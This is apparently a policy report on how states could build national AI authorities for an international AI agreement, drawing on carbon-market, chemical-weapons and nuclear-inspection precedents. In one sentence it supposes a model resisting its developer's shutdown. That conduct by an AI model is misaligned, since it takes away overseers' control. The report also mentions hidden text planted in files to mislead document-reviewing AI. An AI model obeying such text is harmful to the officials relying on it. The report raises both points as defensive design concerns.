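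But the declaration assumes that "competent national authorities" exist, and does not require any government to name one or give it powers, staff or money. In several signatory countries, the best-known AI body has no legal power to oversee anyone. Three days after the signing, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced closer cooperation between the two countries on subjects including AI security and international governance.

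### Bodies that governments could name today

Since 2023 several governments have created institutes to test advanced models and study their risks. These institutes would be the obvious candidates if an agreement required its members to name a national body. China's most important AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is instead a general internet regulator with close ties to the Communist Party.

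These bodies have changed quickly, so each figure carries its date. The older ones may be well below the current level.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Staff or budget | Power to compel information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers' decision, 2023; no statute | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year (2025) | None |
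| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department | Department's decision, 2023; renamed 2025 | $10 million (2024) | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision, 2024 | About 30 staff (2025) | None |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | A state research institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | About 30 staff planned (2024) | None; the ministry has it |
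| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision, 2024 | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, 2025 | A network of universities and other partners (2025) | None |
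| Cyberspace Administration of China | State Council and Communist Party | Several laws, and rules on generative AI from 2023 | No comparable figure | Yes |

The budget figures cover different things. Singapore's funds a centre that also does other research, and Canada's averages C$10 million a year. Even so, the British institute is clearly the largest of the seven, partly because its government started early and paid well enough to attract researchers from AI companies.

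### Skill in one office and power in another

None of the seven institutes can order a company to hand over a model or a document, so they depend on agreements with developers. These can work well. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have let the British and American institutes test models before release. Companies have a reason to cooperate, since they get a free test by capable outsiders, but a company that expects a bad result or doesn't want the delay can refuse. States in an international agreement on advanced AI would need answers from the very companies that have reason to refuse.

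South Korea shows the division between legal power and technical skill most clearly. Its AI Basic Act lets the science minister demand data from companies and send officials to investigate, and backs this with fines, but the people who test models work at the institute. An official with the right to inspect a developer may need the institute to explain the results. The law does put both the power and the skill under the same minister, which should make them easier to combine.

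In the United States these functions are further apart. CAISI has the testers, but another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, controls exports of advanced chips. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. If a foreign secretariat wrote to CAISI about smuggled chips or an incident at a Californian company, CAISI would have no authority over either.

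When the Commerce Department renamed the American centre in 2025, it also assigned the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An office with that task could still answer messages competently, but other members of an agreement might reasonably wonder how hard it would press an American company on their behalf.

China's regulators have more legal power and a different purpose. The 2023 rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to cooperate with inspections and to explain, when asked, where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms. Much of this regulation concerns what a chatbot may say about politics. Enforcing it gives officials experience in obtaining technical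 information from companies, but does not show that they can judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The rules cover only services offered to the public, so a company could train a very capable model for internal use without being subject to them.

China has technical bodies outside the CAC. In 2025 several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as a counterpart to the safety institutes. It includes serious researchers but has no power to regulate. A foreign government could talk to people there who understand the models, but would have to go elsewhere for an inspection.

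A government asked to name one body would therefore have to choose between the institute, which would understand foreign experts' questions, and the ministry or regulator with the legal powers, which might not understand the answers it obtained. The choice matters less if domestic law lets the two work together, for example by allowing a ministry to send the institute's researchers on its inspections.

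Most of these bodies would also do poorly on independence. Britain's institute is part of a department that promotes the technology industry, and Canada's is in a department for innovation and economic development. Japan's belongs to an agency under the economy ministry, which once housed the country's discredited nuclear regulator. These ties matter little while the institutes only run tests and publish research, but they would matter a great deal if an institute had to decide whether a national champion could continue a training run.

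### What the institutes' network asks of its members

The institutes already have an international network. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members, which did not include China or India, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

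The network requires very little of its members. The founders' mission statement sets out shared work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. It specifies no minimum staff or budget, and does not require a member's institute to have legal powers or independence from its ministry. Kenya took part from the start without a dedicated institute. The Paris Declaration gives the network a role in making evaluation methods comparable and available to countries in different regions, but adds no membership conditions.

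Low membership requirements suit this kind of network, because its members mostly exchange methods and run joint tests, and countries with few experts gain the most from taking part. But because the requirements are low, membership shows only that a government has an office or an official interested in the subject. Someone drafting an AI agreement could use the network to train the staff of new authorities, but could not treat membership as proof that a country can supervise an AI developer.

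## Whether the authority must exist before a state joins

An AI agreement could keep a state out until it has a working national authority. The treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and civil aviation do not do this, and drafters have three other ways to get an authority set up. The four designs differ in when the authority must exist and in what a government loses without one:

- Precondition of entry: a state cannot join until someone has checked that its authority works.
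- Deadline after entry: a state joins first and must set up its authority within a fixed time, such as a year.
- Condition for benefits: any state may join, but only a state with an authority gets certain advantages, such as the right to import advanced AI chips.
- Growing duties: a state with no covered activity needs only a point of contact, and must do more once it has large data centres or developers. Nuclear safeguards work partly like this, since states with very little nuclear material have reduced duties.

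A treaty can combine these designs. Carbon markets are the longest-running test of making a benefit conditional on having a national authority. A country could join the climate treaties without an authority, but its projects could not sell carbon credits.

### The approval letter under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialised countries. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), they could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects such as wind farms in developing countries. Governments agreed the detailed rules in 2001 under the UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC. The UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001) states that countries taking part "shall designate a national authority for the CDM".

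That authority's main power was to write a letter, which every project needed:

1. The developer obtained written approval from the national authority of each country involved. The host country's letter also had to confirm that the project would help it achieve sustainable development.
2. An accredited auditor, whom the developer hired, checked the letters and the forecast of emissions.
3. The auditor sent a report, with the host's letter, to the CDM's executive board. Registration became final after eight weeks unless a country involved or three board members asked for a review.

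A missing authority therefore stopped a project without a vote to impose a penalty. It also gave companies that hoped to sell credits a reason to press their government to create an authority. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2006) counted 252 registered projects in July 2006, and UNFCCC's report for 2011 counted more than 3,500 in 72 countries. At least 72 developing countries must have had an authority by then, because no project could register without a letter from one.

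The rule did much less to improve the quality of the authorities. It set no standard for their staff or legal powers, and the auditor had to see the letter but not assess how officials had reached their decision. Host governments also had little reason to refuse approval. A project brought in foreign investment, and developing countries had no emissions limit under the Protocol, so a careless approval did them almost no harm.

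Sutter and Parreño (2007) examined 16 of the earliest registered projects. They estimated that less than 1% of the expected credits came from projects likely to contribute significantly to sustainable development, although every project needed a letter confirming that it would contribute. The sample is small and the result depends on the researchers' own criteria, but it suggests that many of the letters were a formality. A later UNFCCC paper still included "further elaboration of the role" of the national authorities among possible changes to the CDM.

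Industrialised countries faced a stricter test. To use the credits, they needed a national system for estimating emissions, a registry to track credits and an up-to-date yearly inventory. Each country submitted a report to show that it could account for its emissions, and became eligible 16 months later unless the enforcement branch of the Protocol's compliance committee found a failing, so a slow review could not keep a country out indefinitely. The branch could also suspend a country's eligibility later, as it did with Greece from April to November 2008 because of weaknesses in its national system.

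The Protocol thus made capability a condition for relatively rich buyers, while poorer sellers only had to name a body. This requirement was easier for the sellers to meet, but it meant that the weaker check applied in the countries where the projects were.

### The same rule under the Paris Agreement

Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement created a successor to the CDM. The UNFCCC's *Rules, modalities and procedures for the mechanism established by Article 6* (2021) requires a host country to name a national authority and notify the secretariat "prior to participating in the mechanism". The country must also publish the types of project it would consider and explain how they would fit its climate plan. As under the CDM, each project needs the host's approval.

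Governments have named these authorities quickly. The counts below come from UNFCCC (2022) and its later updates, except the 2024 figure, which comes from Carbon Pulse's *Nearly 100 countries submit DNAs to UN* (2024).

| Date | Article 6.4 authorities |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 28 |
| September 2023 | 55 |
| December 2024 | Nearly 100 |
| October 2025 | 116 |
| April 2026 | 126 |

Under Article 6.4, it took about four and a half years from the adoption of the rules for 126 countries to name a national authority. Resolution 1540, which attaches no benefit to naming a point of contact, took twelve years to reach a similar number. Article 6.4 had something of an advantage, since many governments could rename the office they had used for the CDM. But UNFCCC's *Designated National Authorities (DNAs)* lists an authority even for Somalia, the one member without a chemical weapons authority,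 and names its environment ministry in that role.

Fewer governments have reported how they meet the participation requirements. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2025) found that only 32 countries had submitted this information, or just over a quarter of the number with an authority. By the following April, UNFCCC listed completed forms with this information for about 50 of the 126 countries with an authority. The form is a light test, because governments tick "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether they have named an authority.

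There is no published count of the authorities' staff, but the available evidence suggests that their offices are thinly staffed. The February 2026 UNFCCC note *Improving Article 6.4 designated national authorities' access* lists complex rules, "constrained national capacities" and missing legal frameworks among the authorities' difficulties. Dozens of contacts on the public list give a private webmail address, which a government may lose when the official changes jobs.

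Weak authorities can also hold up good projects when a rule requires their approval and their officials can't give it on time. Governments had until the end of 2025 to approve the transfer of old CDM projects to the new market. By that October, the supervisory body had received only 19 requests ready for a decision and approved 14. Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* reports that a six-month extension kept the new market open to roughly a billion old credits.

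Helping them would be fairly cheap. The February note proposed meetings, training, online courses and a better website for about $325,000 plus eight months of staff time. The $325,000 is less than 2% of the mechanism's approved budget for 2026, which UNFCCC's *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body* puts at $20.8 million.

The Paris rules correct one fault of the CDM by giving a host country's authority a reason to refuse authorisation. Host countries now have their own climate targets. If a host lets a buyer abroad count a million tonnes of reductions towards the buyer's target, it must add a million tonnes back to its own emissions account. A careless authorisation can therefore leave the host short of its target. An AI agreement could copy this by imposing some penalty on a host state when its authority approves a data centre that inspectors later find in breach.

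### Why entry might be the best moment

Members can demand more of a government before it joins, because they can still refuse it membership. Lithuania agreed to close both reactors at Ignalina, which supplied most of its electricity, to join the EU in 2004. An existing member would be very unlikely to accept such a demand.

Existing members have much less leverage over a state once it has joined. The OPCW cannot expel a member that never passes an implementing law, and the Marshall Islands took 21 years to pass its own. If the law had been a condition of joining, the government would have had to pass it or stay out of the treaty.

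An AI agency member that had no national authority would also struggle to report on its data centres or let inspectors into them. Yet it could vote on the rules, and perhaps read confidential reports about other members' facilities. Companies and governments abroad might also wrongly assume from its membership that someone supervised its data centres. That could do more harm than if the state had never joined, because people know to be careful with a non-member.

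### What an entry test would leave outside

If the chemical weapons treaty had required members to have a law covering all the basic measures, 63 of its 193 members would have failed the test in July 2025. If EU states had needed both kinds of AI authority to come under the AI Act, 18 of the 27 would have been outside it in June 2026, including France and Germany. Some of these governments would have moved faster if membership had depended on it, so the figures overstate how many states would likely have been excluded. They still suggest that a demanding test would make an AI agreement much smaller, at least for its first few years.

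Excluding states that fail the test would penalise weak governments and help companies that want to avoid supervision. Such a company could build or rent a data centre in an excluded state, where the agency would have no right to inspect it or obtain information about it.

Supporters of a precondition could reply that members should refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members. Exclusion would then hurt a state, and a company would gain little by moving there. This is a good answer if the main chip-producing countries join and can prevent smuggling. If they stay out, a strict entry test mostly hurts the agency.

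An entry test also encourages governments to produce whatever it measures. If they only have to name an authority, they will simply name one, as most did under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement before explaining how they would take part. Testing real capability requires visits and judgement, which would let members fail rivals and pass allies. Even a fair assessment goes out of date, as falling scores in repeat aviation audits show.

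States outside an organisation may also lack the help they need to pass an entry test, since bodies such as the OPCW mainly assist their own members. An AI agency with an entry test would have to offer applicants the same help as members, or the test would favour countries that were already rich.

### Inability or unwillingness

The choice of design reflects a long argument about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, having negotiated them to suit their interests. The Chayeses attributed much non-compliance to unclear rules, limited capacity and the time it takes to change a country's laws and economy, so they favoured clearer rules, open reporting and technical help over sanctions.

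George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it required a large change from that baseline. A deep agreement gives each government more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

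To apply their argument to AI, suppose a government expects to gain $10 billion by letting its leading company ignore a limit on training, and other members have a one-in-two chance of finding out. The penalty must cost the government more than $20 billion, or cheating will pay on average. Technical help would not change this unless it also made detection more likely.

The two schools predict different results for clauses that require a national authority. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most governments without an authority will create one when they get clear instructions, money and time, and requiring one before entry will mainly exclude governments that are willing but poor. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments will readily name an authority, because that commits them to little, but will hesitate to give it power over important companies unless they would lose something by refusing.

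Both explanations can fit the chemical weapons record. Naming an authority is easy, and 192 of 193 members have done it, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But nearly all the states with no reported law said they were drafting one, and many are poor countries with few lawyers to spare, which fits the capacity explanation.

Other cases help to separate the two. Germany, France and the Netherlands had enough money and lawyers but still missed the AI Act's deadline, although the slow passage of new laws fits Chayes and Chayes's account. Somalia named an authority for the carbon market, which could bring it income, but failed to name one for chemical weapons, though its administration was equally limited in both cases.

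Governments seem to have named authorities where doing so could bring in money, rather than where it was easiest. In April 2026 the UNFCCC list had no entry for Australia, Canada, Japan or Norway, although all four could easily have spared an official. The rule requires an authority only from countries that host projects, and these four are more likely to buy credits than to sell them.

Evidence from aviation supports both schools. Thailand created a new authority only when its airlines stood to lose business abroad, and it then needed two years and foreign help to satisfy ICAO. Governments probably need the prospect of a loss or a reward to start building an authority, and staff, money and outside help to finish it quickly. An entry test gives them a reason to start but doesn't supply those resources.

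### Three imagined members

Suppose three states want to join an AI agency. The inactive state has no covered activity. The host state has six large data centres owned by foreign companies, but no important developer. The developer state is home to two of the companies with the most capable models.

| Design | Inactive state | Host state | Developer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition of entry | Stays out, or names an office with nothing to do | Strong pressure if it wants to join; no view of its sites if it fails | Members need it too much to refuse it |
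| Deadline after entry | Little harm if it is late | Data centres run unsupervised in the meantime | A major training run could finish before the deadline |
| Condition for benefits | Little to withhold | No authority, no new chips | Weak if it controls its own chip supply |
| Growing duties | A contact and a yearly check | A register and a right of entry before a site opens | A full regulator from the start |

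For the inactive state, duties that grow with its AI activity are clearly best. A precondition would make it spend scarce money on an authority with nothing to supervise, and if it stayed out of the treaty, the agency might not hear about its first data centre. It may be hard to tell when the state's duties should increase, because a government that keeps no records may not know what its companies have installed. The duties should therefore increase as soon as someone orders the chips or applies for a large power connection. Members that export chips could also report their sales, so that the agency did not depend on the inactive state to notice.

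The lesson of the CDM applies most directly to the host state. Before shipping chips there, an exporting country could demand a letter from the host's authority confirming that it had registered the site and that inspectors could enter. A host without an authority could not send the letter, so the shipment would be delayed and the data centre's owner would press the government to set one up. To avoid empty approvals like those under the CDM, the agency should inspect some sites and stop further shipments if a letter proved false. The pressure would be weaker for the six existing data centres, which already have their chips, but their owners will eventually want replacements.

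A deadline alone would be a poor rule for the host state. Most EU governments missed their deadlines by many months, and six data centres could do a great deal of unsupervised computing in that time.

None of the designs gives the agency much power over the developer state. An agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without that state, so other members would be tempted to accept whatever national authority it offered. The developer state may also design the chips that everyone else wants. Other members could still threaten to keep its companies' models out of their markets, but only if they were willing to do without those models.

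A developer state can, however, require itself to have an authority before it joins. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and ratified the Convention the following month, so the legal powers existed before the treaty bound it. A developer state could do the same by creating its authority in the law that approves the AI agreement. The other large members could agree to ratify only when they had all passed such laws. Each would then have a reason to insist that the others create the necessary powers, and inactive states would not have to wait for any of them.

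## Staff, powers and independence of a minimal national AI authority

The inactive state, the host state and the developer state imagined above would need national AI authorities of very different sizes, but any of them might have to perform the same six tasks: answer urgent messages, register covered activity, obtain and check company data, host international inspectors, protect secrets, and stop or penalise violations. No inspections yet take place under an AI agreement, so a specification for such an authority has to combine precedents from other fields with estimates.

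### Six tasks and the powers they need

| Task | Power the law must give | What fails without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer urgent messages | To reply abroad and report incidents without another ministry's consent | Replies wait for clearance | Precedent: the delays of health focal points |
| Register covered activity | To make owners register chips and large training runs in advance | The register lists only volunteers | Precedent for the duty; estimate for the threshold |
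| Obtain and check company data | To demand records, question staff and enter sites, if necessary without notice | Companies choose what to show | Precedent: chemical weapons laws and EU product rules |
| Host international inspectors | To guarantee them entry and make operators help | An owner can turn the team away | Precedent: chemical weapons inspections |
| Protect secrets | To punish leaks and limit what visitors see and copy | Companies withhold data, or rivals get it | Precedent for company data; estimate for AI models |
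| Stop or penalise violations | To halt a training run, shut down a cluster and impose fines | Companies can ignore the findings | Precedent: nuclear licensing |

The registration threshold largely determines the authority's workload, because inspectors have to verify all the computing power above it, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit data-centre inspections to the largest clusters. A government could combine the two, with a low threshold for registration and a much higher one for regular inspection. A university with a small cluster would then fill in a form once a year and rarely be inspected.

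A law on reporting incidents has to specify who must report, which events, how soon, and what happens if they don't. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 countries that have no leading developer, and found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and it is hard to prove a violation when a company only has to report "promptly". Nineteen of the 27 stated no consequence for failing to report.

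### Powers to hold and powers to borrow

An AI authority should hold the powers it will use often or need within hours, and call on other bodies for the rest, so it doesn't need its own police force.

The authority itself should be able to:

- demand information and require registration
- enter a registered site
- halt a training run for a few days
- write directly to the international agency

It can call on others for these:

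- police, for forced entry, seizures and arrests
- customs, for import records and for holding shipments of chips
- courts, for long shutdowns, the largest fines and prison sentences

Courts are too slow for an emergency stop. A company could finish a training run, or copy the model to another country, before the first hearing. One workable rule would let the head of the authority halt a run for up to seven days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Seven days is an estimate, but some limit is necessary because the authority will sometimes be wrong and halting a run is expensive.

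An authority that relies on another body's powers needs that body to respond in time. It should have written agreements with the police and customs that set response times, and it should test those agreements. Customs might agree, for example, to hold a suspicious shipment for 48 hours on request.

Most governments would at first have to rely on the enforcement powers of existing public bodies. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a part in governing AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Almost half had enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI did, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

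A further risk of borrowing another regulator's reporting rules is that they cover only the events their drafters had in mind, such as a leak of personal data, an interrupted service or a suspicious payment. A model that resisted its developer's attempts to shut it down might cause none of these, in which case nobody would have to report it. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority dealt with a similar gap by telling the firms it supervises to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. An AI authority could use an existing reporting channel but write its own list of reportable events.

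### How to inspect a data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how it could work for American export controls. The company being inspected first supplies its licence, a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph what they find and write a report. They have little to check the chips against without a reliable list, so the register has to exist before inspections begin.

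Inspectors also have to guard against fraud. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for the missing machines, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check the identity of the people they meet and make sure the machines run.

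The number of chips inspectors need to check depends mainly on how small a fraud they want to find. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 5% of them are dummies. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains no dummies is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of discovering the fraud. If only 1% are dummies, they need to check about 300 chips for the same chance. At an estimated five minutes per chip, that takes 25 hours, or about three person-days.

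Sixteen missing chips, about the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would cover, are much harder to find. Inspectors would need to check about 1,700 of the 10,000 chips, which would take roughly 18 person-days. Spot checks are therefore good at finding large diversions but poor at finding small ones from a very large site.

Cheaper methods can help. Avellar and Grunewald suggest live video tours in which the inspector tells staff where to point the camera, and requests that an owner send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours. How quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location also indicates roughly where the chip is. A network of such servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and chip makers could run it. None of these methods is foolproof, since owners could fake the video or distort the timing of the signals. *Verifying International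 Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors could visit a building during construction to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

Under MIRI's draft, operators would declare their workloads, because counting chips does not show what the chips are computing. Inspectors could rerun some of the workloads to check the declarations. If the available methods could not give enough assurance about a cluster, the operator would have to switch it off.

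Checks on how people use finished models are harder still. Many companies already scan usage for prohibited activity, and according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), they could probably add banned AI research to the list with little difficulty. Proving to outside inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder. A state that only hosts data centres could leave most of this work to the international agency, but a state with leading developers needs its own staff who can do it, because its authority has to decide whether to stop a company.

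### How much time inspections take

The closest comparison is probably the cybersecurity inspection of an American nuclear power plant, where inspectors also examine computers at a large guarded site. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), two inspectors and a contractor spend a working week at the plant. They start requesting documents 120 days before the visit, and the report follows within 45 days.

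An inspection by three people over five days takes 15 person-days on site. If preparation, travel and the report take another 15, one inspection needs 30 person-days. This is the estimate used below for a data centre, but it is rough, partly because the auditors found that NRC staff did not always record their inspection time accurately.

The effort put into other nuclear inspections can vary widely. Nuclear Engineering International gives the IAEA's total for 2023. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives the hours for an American power station. Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, gives the effort at Sellafield, a very large nuclear site in England.

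| Inspections | Effort per site |
|---|---|
| US nuclear cybersecurity | 70 inspector-hours on site, once every three years |
| IAEA safeguards, average location, 2023 | About 11 calendar days a year |
| AI data centre, two visits a year (estimate) | 30 person-days a year on site |
| US nuclear power station, all routine inspections | 2,012 hours a year, or about 250 person-days |
| Sellafield, European safeguards inspectors, from 1994 | 1,400 to 1,750 person-days a year |

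Two visits a year would therefore give a data centre more attention than the average IAEA location and far less than an American power station. That seems reasonable for a site where inspectors mainly count chips and check records, but it would be too little for one where a leading developer trains its models.

### Hosting inspectors and protecting secrets

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the CWC UK National Authority's guide for chemical companies, describes what hosting an inspection involves. The OPCW gives 24 to 120 hours' notice of a routine inspection, depending on the chemicals. The authority telephones the company at once, meets the inspectors at the airport, checks their passports and equipment, and takes them to the plant. Two officials and a technical adviser normally stay with the team, which usually has two to four inspectors. Most industrial inspections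 may last up to 24 hours, and some up to 96, with another day for the report.

The number of inspections varies from year to year. Britain received one OPCW inspection in 2022 and ten in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. An authority with just enough escorts for an average year would struggle in a busy one, so other staff should train as escorts too.

The escorts also protect company secrets by keeping the inspection team within the treaty's limits and helping the company negotiate what the team may see. An AI company has more to lose than most chemical firms, because a thief who copied the file containing a trained model would have the whole product. Inspectors should therefore use equipment that the authority has checked, work in a room at the site and leave with results instead of raw data. This is an estimate of the rules needed, based on chemical inspections.

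Military computing needs separate arrangements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) encourages companies to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, which would let inspectors examine the data centres closely without seeing the installations. A national authority could encourage this when it registers a new site.

### How many people

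Staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which requires just over five officials working 1,700 hours each. An on-call rota takes much less staff time. Six officials can do their ordinary jobs and each carry the emergency phone one week in six, and the calls might take up only 0.3 of a post. A very small authority could ask staff at an emergency desk that is already open all night to answer the phone and wake the right official.

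Inspecting twelve data centres twice a year, at 30 person-days per inspection, takes 720 person-days. An inspector has about 200 days a year for this work after holidays and training, so the authority would need about 3.6 inspectors.

The table extends the calculation to the three sizes of authority. All figures are full-time posts.

| Work | No covered activity | Twelve large data centres | Twelve data centres and two leading developers |
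|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Register and company data | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Data-centre inspections | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Hosting international inspectors | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Supervising developers | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Testing models | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Chip and network specialists | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lawyers and investigators | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Information security | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Management and administration | 0.3 | 2 | 8 |
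| **Total** | **1.0** | **14.6** | **81.5** |

A state with no covered activity would need one post in total. There is good precedent for this, since the OPCW considers one or two people enough for a country with little or nothing to declare. At least two named officials should share the post, so that someone can still respond when one is ill. Their main yearly task would be to ask customs about imports of AI chips and to ask electricity companies about large new connections.

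The estimate for the state with twelve data centres is based on officials spending five days each quarter on each site's figures, or 240 days a year in total. It also includes 0.8 of a post for searching for unregistered sites. The time for hosting is based on one international visit to each site a year, with three escorts each spending four days per visit. The estimated numbers of lawyers, security staff, specialists and managers have no close precedent.

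For the state with developers, the largest staffing figures are eight people per developer and 30 for testing. The first is based on the approximate inspection effort at Sellafield, and the second on the staff size of METR, which evaluates advanced models mainly for the risks of autonomous action, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The total of about 80 is more than twice the size of the 36-person unit that evaluates models for the EU, but smaller than the British institute. If a separate institute did the testing, the authority would need about 50 people. If the authority did its own testing and oversaw four developers instead of two, it would need nearly 100.

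The total for twelve data centres moves with the assumptions as follows.

| Assumption | Inspectors | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two visits a year, 30 person-days each | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| One visit a year | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| 60 person-days a visit | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| Emergency desk open day and night | 3.6 | 19.5 |
| Forty data centres instead of twelve | 12 | 27.5 |
| Two resident inspectors at each site | 24 | 35 |
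| One inspector present at each site at all times | 62 | 73 |

Staffing depends most on whether the drafters require inspectors to visit sites or to stay at them. Doubling the length of each visit adds fewer than four people, while keeping one inspector at every site day and night adds 58. MIRI's draft calls for continuous on-site verification and cites the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as a precedent, although it would also allow cameras and other instruments to do some of the verification.

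About nine of the 14.6 posts do not depend on the number of sites, so a country with a single data centre would need nearly ten people, which is excessive. Such a country should share lawyers and security staff with an existing regulator, and perhaps inspectors with a neighbouring country.

These totals also assume that every post is full. At the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls on AI chips, staff turnover of nearly 20% and lengthy reviews cut the number of licences processed by about a quarter, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. If a fifth of an authority's staff left each year, and each departure meant losing a year of work while a successor was hired and trained, the authority would need about 18 posts to get the work of 14.6 people.

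An authority should also plan its staffing several years ahead. GAO, the American government's auditor, found that BIS had grown from 403 to 585 funded positions between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

### Pay and recruitment

AI specialists cost more than most civil servants, but a government can pay them more without raising everyone's salary. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists pay from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines ordinary civil service pay with a technical allowance, which makes up almost half of the total at the highest level.

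At the British institute's rates, the 14.6 posts would cost about £1.5 million a year in pay and pensions if the average salary were £90,000. The 81.5 posts would cost a little over £10 million a year if the average were £110,000. Offices, travel, secure computers and computing power for tests would add to these costs, though many countries would pay less.

Ordinary hiring rules can be as big an obstacle as pay. The British institute worked with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, to devise a faster process for hiring specialists, as the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes. The commission has since offered this approach to other public bodies. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, which makes it harder to use them for favours.

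Security vetting also reduces the number of people an authority can hire. Ordinary British clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence and the highest usually require ten, according to the AI Security Institute. A small country whose best engineers have worked abroad could exclude most of them with rules like these. It could start new staff on work that involves no secrets while vetting continues.

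A minimal authority should hire investigators as well as AI researchers. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Those proportions would not suit every authority, because BIS pursues smugglers around the world, but people who can follow invoices and question witnesses are useful in any chip inspection.

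### What AI tools and contractors can do

AI tools are well suited to paperwork such as comparing serial numbers with customs records, translating documents, looking for gaps in company returns and sorting incoming messages. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the document review their proposals involve.

AI tools would save a small authority a modest amount of staff time. If they halved the time spent on quarterly returns and saved five person-days on each inspection, the authority for twelve data centres would need about 13.4 posts instead of 14.6, since most of its staff would still be visiting sites, giving legal advice or protecting information.

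An authority should not use a developer's model to review that developer's documents. A company could also hide text in a file to mislead the software that reads it. Officials should check a random sample of documents by hand and compare their results with the software's.

Contractors can supply expertise that the authority needs only occasionally. The NRC uses them on its cybersecurity inspections, but they cannot lead an inspection or speak for the regulator. If a data-centre authority followed the same rule and gave a contractor one of the three places on each team, the authority would need 2.4 inspectors of its own instead of 3.6.

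Avellar and Grunewald go further and would let accredited private auditors carry out whole inspections, although the United States has no system for accrediting them yet. This could work for routine counts if the authority chose the auditor and repeated some of the visits itself. An auditor whom the company chose and paid would have a reason to overlook problems.

Some decisions need an official who can answer for them in court or before parliament. These include whether to enter a site against the owner's wishes, whether a company has broken the law, whether to halt a training run, who may see secret data and what to tell the international agency. An AI tool may recommend a decision, but a named person should sign it and record the reasons. That person needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with the tool.

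### Independence inside a ministry that promotes AI

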